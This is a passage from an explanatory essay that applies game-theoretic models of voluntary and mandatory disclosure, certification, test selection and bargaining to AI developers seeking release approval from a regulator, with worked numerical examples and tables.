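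The third condition fails if some developers don't want too large a reward. Suppose half of developers are untested and warrant 60. The other half have a bad result and warrant 30, but want a reward as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a wider release would bring duties they can't handle. If the regulator can't commit to rewards in advance, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If it can, it can offer 75 for silence and 30 for a bad result. Developers with a bad result then prefer to admit it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The regulator now gives those developers exactly what they warrant and is off by 15 only for the untested ones, instead of for everyone. This requires commitment because once a developer has stayed silent, the regulator knows it is untested and would rather give it 60.

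The last condition, which Hart and colleagues call truth-leaning, rules out some strange equilibria. In their example of a professor and a dean, a fifth of professors have only good news, a paper acceptance, and are worth 102. Another 5% have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, no professor shows anything and all are paid the overall average of 60, because the dean believes that anyone who produced an acceptance letter would probably be hiding a rejection too. Standard ways of discarding implausible equilibria don't remove this one, but truth-leaning does, because a dean who takes the letter at face value would pay 102 for it.

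Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent, which in the United States prevents a jury from holding a defendant's silence against them. The theorem implies that a decision-maker who only wants accurate outcomes should not commit to such a rule. In the 30-60-90 example, suppose a law made the regulator treat every silent developer as untested and give it 60. Developers with a bad result would get 60 too, and the average payoff would rise from 60 to 67.5. If the regulator's loss is the square of its error, its average loss would rise from 150 to 225. Developers should favor such a rule before they test, and so should any that later find a bad result.

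Mandatory disclosure would eliminate that loss, which no published schedule can do. A schedule only changes what developers get for each report, so those with bad results can still stay silent.

### When the regulator can only approve or refuse

Hart and colleagues assume the reward can be any number. They discuss earlier work by Glazer and Rubinstein showing that a regulator choosing only between accepting and rejecting can do as well in some equilibrium as it could with commitment. But Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, finds that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the regulator has a limited number of options.

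In the example, an aircraft manufacturer wants the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new design. Half of designs are good. If a design is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of this, such as a mechanical failure in a test flight, two times in three. It has no evidence about the other bad designs or about good ones. Approving a good design is worth 1 to the FAA and approving a bad one is worth −2, so it approves if the chance that the design is good is at least 2/3.

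Suppose manufacturers hide all their bad evidence. Half of the silent manufacturers then have good designs, and the FAA refuses them all. A manufacturer with bad evidence therefore gains nothing by hiding it, and truth-leaning requires it to disclose. If all of them disclose, three quarters of the silent manufacturers have good designs, and the FAA approves them all. Manufacturers with bad evidence would then gain by hiding it again. Neither pattern is stable, and no mixture of the two satisfies truth-leaning.

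In all the game's other equilibria, manufacturers hide bad evidence at least a quarter of the time, the FAA refuses every design, including the good ones, and the manufacturer's ex ante payoff is 0. So in this case the failure of truth-leaning makes it harder to predict how much evidence manufacturers will disclose, but not what they will earn.

Mandatory disclosure would raise a manufacturer's ex ante payoff from 0 to 2/3, because the FAA would approve every manufacturer without bad evidence, which is two thirds of them. The FAA's average payoff would also rise, from 0 to 1/6, even though it would approve some bad designs whose faults nobody had found.

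Jiang solves the problem of the missing equilibrium by making the manufacturer slightly unsure how lenient the FAA is. Silence then has some small chance of success, while admitting to bad evidence has practically none, so manufacturers hide all their bad evidence and the FAA almost always refuses. More generally, a developer that is unsure how high the regulator's bar is always wants the regulator to think a little better of it, just as it would if its reward rose gradually with the regulator's opinion. The regulator's beliefs after each report then don't depend on where the bar is.

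The same reasoning applies to the uniform example with the bar at 0.40, where in one equilibrium every developer stayed silent and won approval. A developer with a result of 0.9 that isn't quite sure of the bar will show its result as a precaution. So will a developer with 0.8, and so on down to the usual cutoff of 1/3. The regulator then refuses the silent developers, and a quarter of all developers lose approval only because they have no test to show. The mandate is then worth having, because it raises the average payoff from 0.45 to 0.70.

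## When the developer chooses which tests to run

In the models so far, whether a developer had a test result was random. Real developers choose their tests, and outsiders may never learn which ones they ran. This matters because a developer that can prove good results has a reason to look for them, and the regulator knows this.

In Escudé's model of covert learning, the developer and the regulator start with the same prior about whether an AI model is safe. The developer can then run any test it chooses at no cost. A test can lead the developer to any set of beliefs, as long as their average, weighted by probability, equals the prior. With a prior of 1/2, for example, a test could have a 5/9 chance of leaving the developer 90% confident that the AI model is safe, and a 4/9 chance of leaving it certain that the AI model is unsafe. The regulator sees neither the test nor the result.

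The developer then makes a statement. Escudé's "verifiability structure" lists the statements available at each belief. Under cheap talk, the list is the same at every belief. If auditors certify any developer whose belief is at least 9/10, developers at or above that level have one extra statement. Under mandatory disclosure, each developer can state only its true belief. In every case the list depends only on the developer's belief, so a developer may be able to prove how safe its model looks, but it can't directly prove which tests it ran or how many.

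### Why the regulator learns whatever the developer learned

The results depend on whether the developer can "prove news better than the prior". This requires at least one possible statement that would give the developer a higher payoff than it gets at the prior, even if the regulator assumes the statement comes from the worst developer able to make it. Cheap talk never meets this condition, because a developer that knows its model is unsafe can say anything a better one can. Full verifiability meets it unless the developer already gets its highest possible payoff at the prior.

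By Escudé's Theorem 1, when the condition holds, only the worst developer able to make a given statement makes it. The regulator correctly reads every statement in the most sceptical way, and so learns everything the developer learned. This is true even under partial verifiability, where the regulator might be unable to tell developers apart if their evidence were fixed.

Suppose auditors certify any belief of at least 1/2, and the regulator thinks that certified developers are at 4/5. A developer could secretly switch to an easier test that leaves it at exactly 1/2 when it passes. It would pass more often and still get the treatment meant for developers at 4/5. If every developer would do this, the regulator has to assume 1/2, the lowest belief that earns the certificate.

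The developer deceives nobody in the end, but it can still benefit from choosing to stay partly ignorant. In the earlier example with an approval threshold of 3/4, the lenient test gave a payoff of 2/3 only to a developer that could commit to it. A developer that starts out ignorant and can prove exactly what it finds gets the same 2/3 without any commitment. It runs the lenient test in secret and stops there, because learning more would only turn some of its approvals into refusals.

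### A certificate that makes developers worse off

If the developer can't prove anything more favorable than the regulator's prior belief, its best option is to run no tests and accept the payoff it gets under that prior (Proposition 1). That payoff may be large for a developer the regulator already trusts, and new ways of proving claims can put that payoff at risk.

Escudé gives an example that fits staged release. The developer gets 0 if the regulator refuses release, 2 if it allows limited release and 3 if it allows full release. The regulator refuses if its belief that the system is safe is below 2/5, allows full release if that belief is 4/5 or higher, and allows limited release otherwise. Escudé doesn't state the prior, but the payoffs he reports imply that it is 1/2. Under cheap talk, the developer runs no tests, the regulator allows limited release, and the developer gets 2.

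Now suppose auditors start certifying beliefs of at least 9/10, but nobody has to apply for the certificate. If the regulator still allowed limited release for developers that say "we do not know", a developer could secretly run the test described above. Five times in nine it would reach 9/10, show the certificate and get 3. The other four times it would say it didn't know and get 2. Its average payoff would be 2.56, so every developer would run the test. But then the only developers saying "we do not know" would be those that know their models are unsafe, and the regulator would refuse them. The developer's average payoff falls to 3 × 5/9, or 5/3.

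A developer can't avoid this by actually running no tests. It would still have to say "we do not know", and the regulator would refuse it along with the other developers that say so.

Escudé calculates only these two payoffs, but his Propositions 2 and 3 can be used to calculate others from the same numbers. Proposition 2 covers the developer's best case, its commitment payoff. The developer gets this payoff, whatever its prior and payoff function, if at every belief it can make a statement that no developer with a lower belief can make. Full verifiability and mandatory disclosure both meet this condition. In the example, the developer would choose a test that leaves its belief at 4/5 a quarter of the time and at 2/5 otherwise, for an average payoff of 9/4.

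By Proposition 3, the regulator does best by giving credit only for conclusive proof that the model is safe. The developer then has no use for a test that leaves any doubt, so both it and the regulator learn whether the model is safe. The developer gets 3 half the time, for an expected payoff of 3/2. Mandatory testing would produce the same payoff if the required test were perfect and the developer had to report the result.

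The table adds a second column for a developer with a prior of 1/3, which the regulator would refuse if it had no evidence.

| What the developer can prove or must do | Payoff, prior of 1/2 | Payoff, prior of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| It can prove nothing (cheap talk) | 2 | 0 |
| It can prove only a belief of at least 9/10 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| It can prove exactly what it found, or must report it | 2.25 | 1.67 |
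| It can prove only that the model is certainly safe | 1.50 | 1 |
| It must run a perfect test and report the result | 1.50 | 1 |

With a prior of 1/3, every kind of verifiability in the table gives the developer a higher payoff than none, because the developer has no trust to lose. With a prior of 1/2, the payoff first falls and then rises as the developer becomes able to prove more. It falls with the 9/10 certificate, which makes saying "we do not know" worthless without offering a replacement. It rises under full verifiability because a developer with mediocre news can prove that the news is no worse than mediocre.

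A second certificate would fix the problem. If auditors also certified beliefs of at least 2/5, the developer could choose a test that leaves the belief at 9/10 a fifth of the time and at 2/5 otherwise. Its payoff would be 2.2, more than it got under cheap talk. The lower certificate would look pointless on its own, since it only gets the developer the limited release that it used to get without testing.

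Unlike the developer, the regulator prefers the cruder scheme with a single certificate, because it ends up better informed. Its belief is then 9/10 or 0, compared with 4/5 or 2/5 under full verifiability. If the regulator agrees to check intermediate claims, it gives the developer a way to commit to learning less.

### Which kinds of extra proof are safe for the developer

Escudé shows in Theorems 2(a) and 2(b) which improvements in verifiability can't hurt the developer. For any verifiability structure, one can list the beliefs at which a developer can make a statement that no developer with a lower belief can. With only the 9/10 certificate, the list contains 0 (since no belief is lower) and 9/10. With full verifiability, it contains every belief.

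By Theorem 2(a), if the developer can already prove news better than the prior, a change that adds beliefs to this list and removes none never lowers its payoff. Conversely, by Theorem 2(b), if a change removes even one belief from the list, then for some prior and payoff function the developer could prove good news before the change and is strictly worse off after it.

A developer should therefore welcome a new standard that adds a finer grade, but be wary of one that replaces the existing standard with a higher pass mark. Suppose auditors in the example certify beliefs of at least 4/5, which gives the developer a payoff of 1.88. Adding a 9/10 certificate doesn't change the payoff, but replacing the 4/5 certificate with the 9/10 one lowers it to 1.67.

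Letting the developer block publication of an auditor's report also removes nothing from the list, so it doesn't harm a developer that can already prove good news. It also doesn't help a developer that could already prove every belief. Silence was worth more in the 30-60-90 example only because some developers there really had no result.

Theorem 2(a) doesn't rule out a lower payoff for a developer that starts out unable to prove anything good. The drop from 2 to 1.67 happened to such a developer. This may be the relevant case for AI developers, since safety auditing is new and many models reach the public without it.

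### A duty to report can stop the testing

Full verifiability and mandatory disclosure gave the same payoff in the table because the developer could finely adjust its test and prove any belief, including that it had learned nothing. The payoffs differ if the developer has fewer choices. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) model a seller who can choose only a perfect test or no test.

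Suppose the payoffs are the same, the prior is 1/2, reporting is voluntary, and a developer that hasn't tested its model can't prove that it hasn't. The regulator takes silence to mean a failed test, so the developer tests its model and gets 3/2 on average. If the law makes developers report every result, and they obey, silence means there was no test. The developer can then decline to test, keep the regulator's belief at 1/2 and get 2. The reporting duty raises the developer's payoff and leaves the regulator with no information. With a prior of 1/3, the developer would still run the test, because the regulator would refuse without it.

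Tests also cost money. Shavell (1994) observed that firms have more reason to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse firms that differ in how much it costs them to learn how dangerous their product is. They argue that learning is worth more when disclosure is voluntary, both because a firm that has tested can hide a bad result and because a firm that hasn't tested is suspected of hiding one.

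The uniform example from the previous section, where quality could be anything between 0 and 1, shows how large both effects can be. Suppose the cost of a test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8/27 (about 0.30). If reporting is voluntary, three quarters of developers test in equilibrium. A developer that stays silent earns 1/3, while one that tests expects a reward of 0.56, which is 0.22 more. If reporting is mandatory, the expected reward is 0.50 with or without a test, so no developer tests.

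| | Voluntary reporting | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with a test | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Expected reward without a test | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Share of developers that test | 75% | 0% |
| Average reward minus testing costs | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Developers as a group gain 0.08 from the mandate, which is exactly what they used to spend on tests. The mandate hurts only the 19% of developers whose testing costs are below about 0.06, because they could cheaply look for good results and hide bad ones. Companies that already have large testing teams might therefore oppose a reporting duty that their competitors would welcome.

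In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still do some testing under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. But they probably test too little. If demand is linear, a test is worth half as much to the firm as it is to society. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and reveal more favorable results, while mandatory disclosure makes them reveal unfavorable results too. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which.

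Liability can remove the difference between the rules. If a firm must compensate its customers for all harm, even when it wasn't careless, customers don't care how risky the product is and the firm gains nothing by hiding the risk. If the firm is liable only when it was careless, it takes enough care to avoid liability, customers bear the losses, and the rules differ as before. But full compensation is hard to imagine for the largest harms that a safety case has to rule out.

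If a government could make firms run the right tests, a duty to report would have no drawback. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that governments know enough to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a firm that may be fined for concealing what it found. Stricter enforcement makes the firm report less selectively, but also search less. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) recounts a result of Dye's in which customers receive damages and a seller discloses less if an auditor is more likely to catch it hiding something. Higher damages reduced disclosure for the same reason. The paper also describes a reply by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024), who find that higher damages don't reduce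 disclosure if the seller's reputation suffers enough.

Friehe and Schulte (2026), in *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of product risk information*, compare how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect testing, considering observability, liability and correlation between the risks of different products. Their earlier paper on firms that need regulatory approval, *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, found that a firm may test too little if it isn't liable for all the harm it causes, but that it may also test too much. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites Friehe and Schulte's 2026 paper to warn that AI companies' reports from before and after a disclosure law may differ because the companies have changed which tests they run.

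### Tests that are easy to pass

A developer that tests must still decide how demanding the test should be. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model a seller who secretly chooses from a set of tests, each of which may fail to produce a usable result. The buyer learns which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result. As in Dye's model, a seller with a bad result can claim to have none.

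They find that the seller chooses the test for which silence would earn the least if the buyer knew the choice. Because the buyer can't see the choice, silence earns the same price whichever test the seller has run. If the buyer would pay less for silence knowing that the seller had run another test, that test must let the seller hide worse results. The seller could then secretly switch to it, show the good results, and stay silent about the bad ones, for which the buyer would pay too much.

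In the uniform example, suppose every test fails to produce a result a quarter of the time. If the developer uses a pass/fail test and the regulator expects a pass mark of 1/2, the developer gets 0.35 when it stays silent. If it secretly lowers the pass mark to 1/3, it gets 2/3 when it passes, which happens half the time, and 0.35 otherwise. Its average is then 0.508 instead of 0.50. This small gain is enough to rule out a pass mark of 1/2 as an equilibrium. At a pass mark of 1/3, the developer also gets 1/3 when it stays silent, which is the lowest payoff from silence under any pass mark.

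This test is too easy to be very informative. A model of quality 0.35 passes and earns 2/3, although its quality is much closer to the 1/3 that silent developers earn. If a regulator required a pass mark of at least 0.58, the average squared error in its estimates would fall by about a fifth, but the developer's average reward would still be 1/2. In DeMarzo and colleagues' version with testing costs, a minimum standard also means fewer sellers pay for a test.

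Developers sometimes choose tests that suit the regulator. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller prefers tests that are more accurate and that produce a result more often. A seller that already has good news privately will pick a harder test to prove it. Sellers also choose easier tests if each gain in confidence is worth less to them than the last, and harder tests if it is worth more.

### Riskier models

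The ability to hide bad results can also affect what a developer builds. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) study someone who chooses between projects with uncertain outcomes and may later be able to show an observer the result. They find that this person favours riskier projects, even if those are worse on average.

Suppose a developer can build a model in one of two ways, and the regulator can't see which. The cautious design always has a quality of 0.5. The risky design has a quality of 0.9 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.45. The developer will have a provable result half the time. Its reward is the regulator's estimate of the model's quality.

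If the regulator expects the cautious design, a developer that stays silent gets 0.5. But a developer that secretly chooses the risky design can show 0.9 a quarter of the time, stay silent otherwise, and average 0.6. The regulator therefore can't expect caution. In equilibrium, the developer chooses the risky design, gets 0.3 when it stays silent, and averages 0.45. It would prefer to commit to the cautious design and get 0.5.

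Mandatory disclosure solves this problem. If the developer must show every result it has, switching to the risky design when the regulator expects the cautious one brings it only 0.475 on average. It therefore keeps the cautious design, and the mandate raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.5. In the previous section's uniform example, a mandate left the developer's average payoff unchanged because the developer had no choice about the model itself.

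Someone who wants to embarrass the developer can make it too cautious rather than too willing to take risks. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Porath (2016) adds a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project. The person choosing the project takes too much risk if they have better access to information than the challenger, and too little if the challenger has better access. An AI company that expects outside researchers to publicise its model's worst failures would have reason to build a more predictable model, though perhaps a less useful one.

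### If an auditor can see the test log

Escudé assumes that two developers with the same belief can make the same statements, regardless of how they formed that belief. That assumption fails if an auditor can inspect a log of every test a developer ran. The developer can then prove that it didn't look for something, or that it ran one test and stopped.

This would help the developer in the example with the 9/10 certificate. An untested developer could show an empty log and get 2 again. It could do better by running a test that leaves it at 9/10 a fifth of the time and at 2/5 otherwise. From the log, the regulator could tell that a developer without the certificate is at 2/5, not 0, so it would allow the developer limited release. The payoff would be 2.2, compared with 1.67 without the log, even if the auditor certified nothing new about the results.

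*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) gives an example in which secrecy lowers the developer's payoff just as much. The original example is about a professor who wants a pay raise, but it can also describe staged release. The prior probability that a model is safe is 1/5. Limited release is worth 1 to the developer and requires the regulator to believe the model is safe with probability at least 2/5. Full release is worth 1.2 and requires 4/5. If the regulator can watch the testing, the developer runs a test that passes every safe model and three eighths of unsafe ones. Half of all models then pass, a passing model is safe with probability exactly 2/5, and the developer's expected payoff is 0.50.

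If the testing is private, the developer can prove each result but can hide later ones. After passing the first test, it would secretly run a perfect one, then show a good result or hide a bad one and keep the limited release. The regulator knows this, so it discounts the first pass. The developer's best option is then a stricter first test that passes only one in sixteen unsafe models and leads straight to full release. A quarter of all models pass, so the payoff is 0.30. (Lou's draft gives the chance of passing as 40%, which doesn't match the test it describes.) With a complete log, the developer could prove that it had stopped after the first test, and its payoff would return to 0.50.

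Secrecy can also push developers into doing more research than they would like. According to Lou, Henry (2009) finds that a researcher working in private may do extra work to offset suspicions of selective reporting. By contrast, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that a duty to disclose does not change the outcome if the audience can watch the testing and every finding is provable.

A regulator may be better off without a log of the developer's tests. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, compare hidden and observed testing when evidence costs money, an auditor charges a fee to certify it, and the developer's reward is proportional to the regulator's estimate. The developer would like to commit to not testing, since tests cost money and don't raise its average reward. If the regulator can observe testing, that commitment is credible, and the regulator learns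 nothing. If testing is hidden and cheap enough, the developer tests in the hope of getting a good result to disclose. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that the regulator never does better by observing the testing, and does strictly worse whenever the developer would have tested in secret.

They also find that a small certification fee can make the regulator better off. If certification is free, the developer learns nothing and has that fact certified. With a fee, a developer that has learned nothing would rather stay silent than pay. It is then tempted to look for evidence good enough to be worth certifying.

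These results assume that the regulator can only observe the tests. A regulator that can also dictate them doesn't need secrecy to make the developer test, and in the staged-release example it would hold the developer's payoff to 3/2. Access to the log and control over the tests therefore have opposite effects on the developer's payoff, even though a single audit law might provide for both.

Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator should hold confidential, mandatory evaluation logs, so that someone can compare what companies publish with what they found. An incomplete log would be of some use for that, but it couldn't prove that a developer hadn't looked for risks. A log of tests could miss much of what a developer knows, because the developer can learn a lot about a model without running anything it would call a test, for example from employees who use the model every day.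 Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm has no information about its product, but that the state can sometimes find out when a firm does have information. They admit that these assumptions are in tension, but note that the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

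## When the regulator sets terms after seeing the evidence

In every example so far, a regulator that was confident enough in a model allowed its release without conditions. In practice, it may attach conditions, such as extra monitoring, a payment into a compensation fund or free use of the model by public agencies. If the regulator sets the conditions after reading the safety case, and the developer can only accept them or walk away, evidence that the model is safe helps the developer, but evidence of how much the developer would gain from the release can hurt it. The same thing happened to the buyer who proved that a product was worth 10 to her.

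A safety case can easily contain information about a developer's costs and expected earnings. A developer that argues one more safeguard would be too expensive has to show what the safeguard costs, and probably what the model would earn without it.

### A demand the developer can only accept or refuse

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, study the same kind of bargain between a shopper and a monopolist. Their numerical example also applies to a developer that has already proved its model safe enough. Deployment is worth *v* to the developer, where *v* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows it. The regulator demands conditions that lower the developer's payoff by *d* and raise the regulator's by the same amount. The developer accepts if *v* is at least *d*, and its payoff is then *v* − *d*.

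If the regulator has no evidence about *v*, the developer accepts a demand of *d* with probability 1 − *d*. The regulator's expected payoff is *d*(1 − *d*), which is highest at 1/4, when *d* is 1/2. Half of developers accept that demand and keep 1/4 on average, so the developer's ex ante payoff is 1/8. The other half refuse and don't deploy, though they would have gained from deploying on easier terms.

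If the law forces developers to reveal *v*, the regulator demands all of it. Every developer deploys and gets 0, and the regulator's expected payoff is 1/2. The regulator gains 1/4, twice what the developer loses, because deployments that previously would not have happened now go ahead. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) similarly argues that, for disclosure in general, the bargaining power a firm loses is mostly a transfer to whoever it deals with, so firms' complaints overstate the loss to society.

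The regulator in this example cares only about what it extracts from the developer. This assumption fits a large customer, or a government bargaining over money, better than it fits a safety agency. An agency that also wanted the public to have the model would ask for less.

Letting the developer choose whether to reveal *v* doesn't help it if its only options are to reveal *v* exactly or reveal nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that no developer can then do better than it would with no evidence. Suppose the regulator demanded 0.4 from silent developers. Every developer above 0.4 would stay silent, because revealing *v* would leave it with 0. But the regulator could then collect an average of 0.25 by demanding 1/2, which half of all developers would accept, and only 0.24 by demanding 0.4, which 60% would accept. The demand on silent developers therefore never falls below 1/2. In one equilibrium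 it is 1, because the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the most to gain, so every developer reveals *v* and gets 0.

### Proving a range

The developer can do better if it can prove that *v* lies in some range without proving its exact value. In the best equilibrium with ranges, developers with *v* above 1/2 prove only that it is above 1/2, those with *v* between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that it is in that range, and so on down. The regulator demands the lowest value in whichever range the developer proves.

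| Range the developer proves | Share of developers | Demand | Average the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| (halving each time) | | | |
| All developers | 1 | 1/3 on average | 1/6 |

The regulator has no reason to demand more than 1/2 in the top range, because that demand always succeeds, while a demand of 0.6 would succeed four times in five and bring in 0.48 on average. The developer can't do better either. If its *v* is 0.7, it can't prove that *v* is below 1/2. If it proves some other range, such as 0.65 to 0.75, the regulator assumes *v* is 0.75 and demands that much.

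Compared with no evidence, the developer's payoff rises from 1/8 to 1/6 and the regulator's from 1/4 to 1/3. Developers above 1/2 face the same demand in both cases. Those below 1/2 gain because they now get terms they can accept, whereas without evidence they rejected the regulator's terms.

Unraveling doesn't break up these groups. In Grossman's example of the box of apples, the seller with the most apples gains by proving how many it holds. Here the developer that would most like to stand out is the one at the bottom of its group's range, with the least to gain from deployment. It keeps nothing whether it proves the range or its exact value, so it has no reason to leave the group.

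To use this, a developer would need someone, such as an accounting firm, to certify that its expected profit lies within a given range without showing the regulator its books. Ali and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could do something similar for shoppers. The two sides would also have to settle on the same ranges. A regulator that assumes the top of every range can still push the developer's payoff down to 0.

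### How much a developer could gain, and how much it could lose

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, no set of ranges gives the developer an average payoff above 1/6. *From Design to Disclosure* lets the developer make any true statement about *v*, including one that covers two separate ranges. For example, all developers with values between 0.265 and 0.47, or at least 0.94, could prove only that *v* is in one of those two ranges. The regulator's best demand for this group is 0.265, because too few developers are at 0.94 or above to justify demanding 0.94. Developers between 0.47 and 0.94 form a second group and face a demand of 0.47, and those below 0.265 use halving ranges as before. The developer's average payoff rises to about 0.185.

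More complicated groupings can bring the developer's payoff as close to 1/4 as one likes. It can't go above 1/4, because the two sides together have only 1/2 to share, and the regulator can always ignore the evidence, demand 1/2 and get an expected payoff of 1/4.

The general theorem compares voluntary disclosure with information design, in which someone who knows *v* commits in advance to a plan for what the regulator will learn. Any pair of average payoffs that such a plan could produce is also, almost exactly, the outcome of some equilibrium in which the developer commits to nothing. The theorem needs three conditions:

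- No developer ever gains by revealing everything about itself.
- For every statement, there is a type that no developer able to make the statement would want the regulator to take it for. Here it is the one with the most to gain.
- A small change in the regulator's beliefs doesn't greatly change what it gets or, in most cases, what it demands.

The first condition is the main difference from the earlier sections, where the best developer always wanted to reveal everything. The proof also needs each possible value of *v* to be unlikely on its own. Suppose instead that deployment is worth either 4 or 10, with equal probability. With no evidence, the regulator demands 10 and the developer gets nothing. A plan could group two thirds of the cases worth 10 with all the cases worth 4, and the regulator would then be willing to demand only 4 from that group. But without commitment, every developer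 whose deployment is worth 10 would join the group, and the regulator would go back to demanding 10.

In the uniform example, the possible payoffs are as follows:

| What the developer can show about *v* | Its lowest average payoff | Its highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Everything or nothing, as it chooses | 0 | 1/8 |
| Any true range, as it chooses | 0 | 1/6 |
| Any true statement, as it chooses | 0 | almost 1/4 |
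| Its exact value, by law | 0 | 0 |

The January 2026 revision of *From Design to Disclosure* concludes in its abstract that verifiability "can empower the sender" when the other side has the bargaining power. The table supports this, but it also shows that verifiability can leave the developer with less than the 1/8 it would get if it could prove nothing. Truth-leaning only partly narrows the range, because it ensures that every deployment goes ahead but doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. A developer facing a demand it would refuse gains nothing by hiding *v*, so it reveals *v* and accepts a lower demand.

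One way to protect the weaker side is to stop the stronger one from using the evidence. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers would otherwise feel compelled to reveal them. A law that kept a safety regulator from considering a developer's profits would guarantee the developer a payoff of 1/8 in the example, but it would also rule out the equilibria in which both sides do better.

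### Leaving the market, or choosing between two

A developer that dislikes a country's terms can withdraw from that country. *From Design to Disclosure* also models this kind of negotiation, in which one side proposes a policy, the other can veto it, and neither side pays the other.

Suppose a government wants a developer to run as large a supervised public service as possible. The developer would prefer a service of size *s*, which only it knows, and its loss is the distance between the actual size and *s*. The government proposes a size, and if the developer rejects it, the developer leaves and the size is 0. The developer will therefore accept any size up to 2*s*. A government that knew *s* would propose exactly 2*s*, and the developer would be no better off than if it had left. If *s* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the developer's average gain over leaving is 1/4 with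 no evidence, 0 under forced disclosure and 1/3 with the halving ranges.

Competition between governments changes this. Ali and colleagues also study two sellers competing for one buyer. The sellers could be two countries competing to host a developer that must choose one of them. The countries are at −1 and 1 on a line, and the developer is at a random point between them. Its distance from each country is the cost of adapting to that country's rules. With no evidence, each country demands 2, and the developer's total cost averages 2.5.

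If both countries learn the developer's position, the farther one cuts its demand to 0 to win it over, and the nearer one can charge only the difference in distance. The developer's total cost then falls to 1.5 on average. If the developer hides its position from the nearer country when it strongly prefers that country, while revealing it to the farther one, the average falls to 1.25. Forced disclosure left the developer with nothing when it faced a single regulator, but it lowers the developer's total cost when two compete. All-or-nothing evidence is enough, so the developer doesn't need to be able to prove that its position lies within a range.

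### Evidence that turns up during the talks

The developer may not know at the start what deployment is worth. *Bargaining with hard evidence* (Eső and Wallace, 2019) studies a buyer and a seller who may each find proof of a good's value while they negotiate. Each can hide what it finds, and neither can prove that it has found nothing. Suppose the good is a deployment permit that will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0 to the developer, and the regulator keeps naming prices until the developer accepts one. If the regulator finds proof that the permit is worth 1, it shows the proof and charges 1, but it hides proof that the permit is worth 0. The developer shows proof that the permit is worth 0 and hides proof that it is worth 1.

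The longer the regulator goes without showing proof that the permit is valuable, the less an uninformed developer thinks it is worth. At first the regulator asks a price that only a developer with private good news would accept. Later it lowers the price to one that an uninformed developer will also accept, and they settle.

*Persuasion and Pricing* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, works through a case in which high and low value are equally likely and neither side minds waiting. If the model's unit of time is a month, each side finds proof at a rate of about 5% a month, and the talks end after 22 months. A regulator left with a valuable permit at the end can get 0.5 for it elsewhere. The first price is 0.54. If no proof comes out, the two sides settle at 0.46 after about three months.

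If the developer finds proof twice as fast, the first price drops to 0.51, but the parties settle in less than a month, at 0.49. On these numbers the developer's ex ante payoff falls from 0.032 to 0.020, because it has less chance to discover that the permit is worthless before paying for it. This small profit depends on the suspicion that concealment creates. If neither side could hide anything, the regulator could ask for 0.5 immediately, and the developer's expected profit would be zero.

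When delay reduces the total that the two sides share, Eső and Wallace find that improving either side's ability to find proof shortens the delay and raises that total. The developer doesn't necessarily get more, as the example shows. With no deadline, perfectly patient parties never agree without evidence, while parties that are even slightly impatient agree at once if the regulator can revise its price often enough.

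### When the rules come first

In all these examples the regulator tailors its demand to each developer. A safety standard announced beforehand works differently and can raise the developer's payoff. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Customers pay for safety, so revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety improvement it makes.

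| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule in the middle row makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. Under an equal split of revenue, the developer would stop investing in safety, since the specialist would have to reach 0.49 anyway. But two small improvements cost less than one large one. The companies are assumed to choose the split with the highest combined payoff, so they give the developer 88% of the revenue, which is enough to make it do half the safety work but leaves the specialist with no profit. In simulations, Laufer and colleagues find that safety also falls under three other common bargaining rules.

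The rule in the last row leaves both companies better off than no rule, although it costs both of them more. Each would like the other to invest more in safety, but neither can rely on a promise to do so. For instance, once the developer has invested, the specialist does best by investing less than it promised. A binding minimum for both solves this problem, and Laufer and colleagues point out that the companies would be willing to pay for one. They prove that some slightly higher minimum for both companies always leaves both better off, as long as each gets a share of the revenue.

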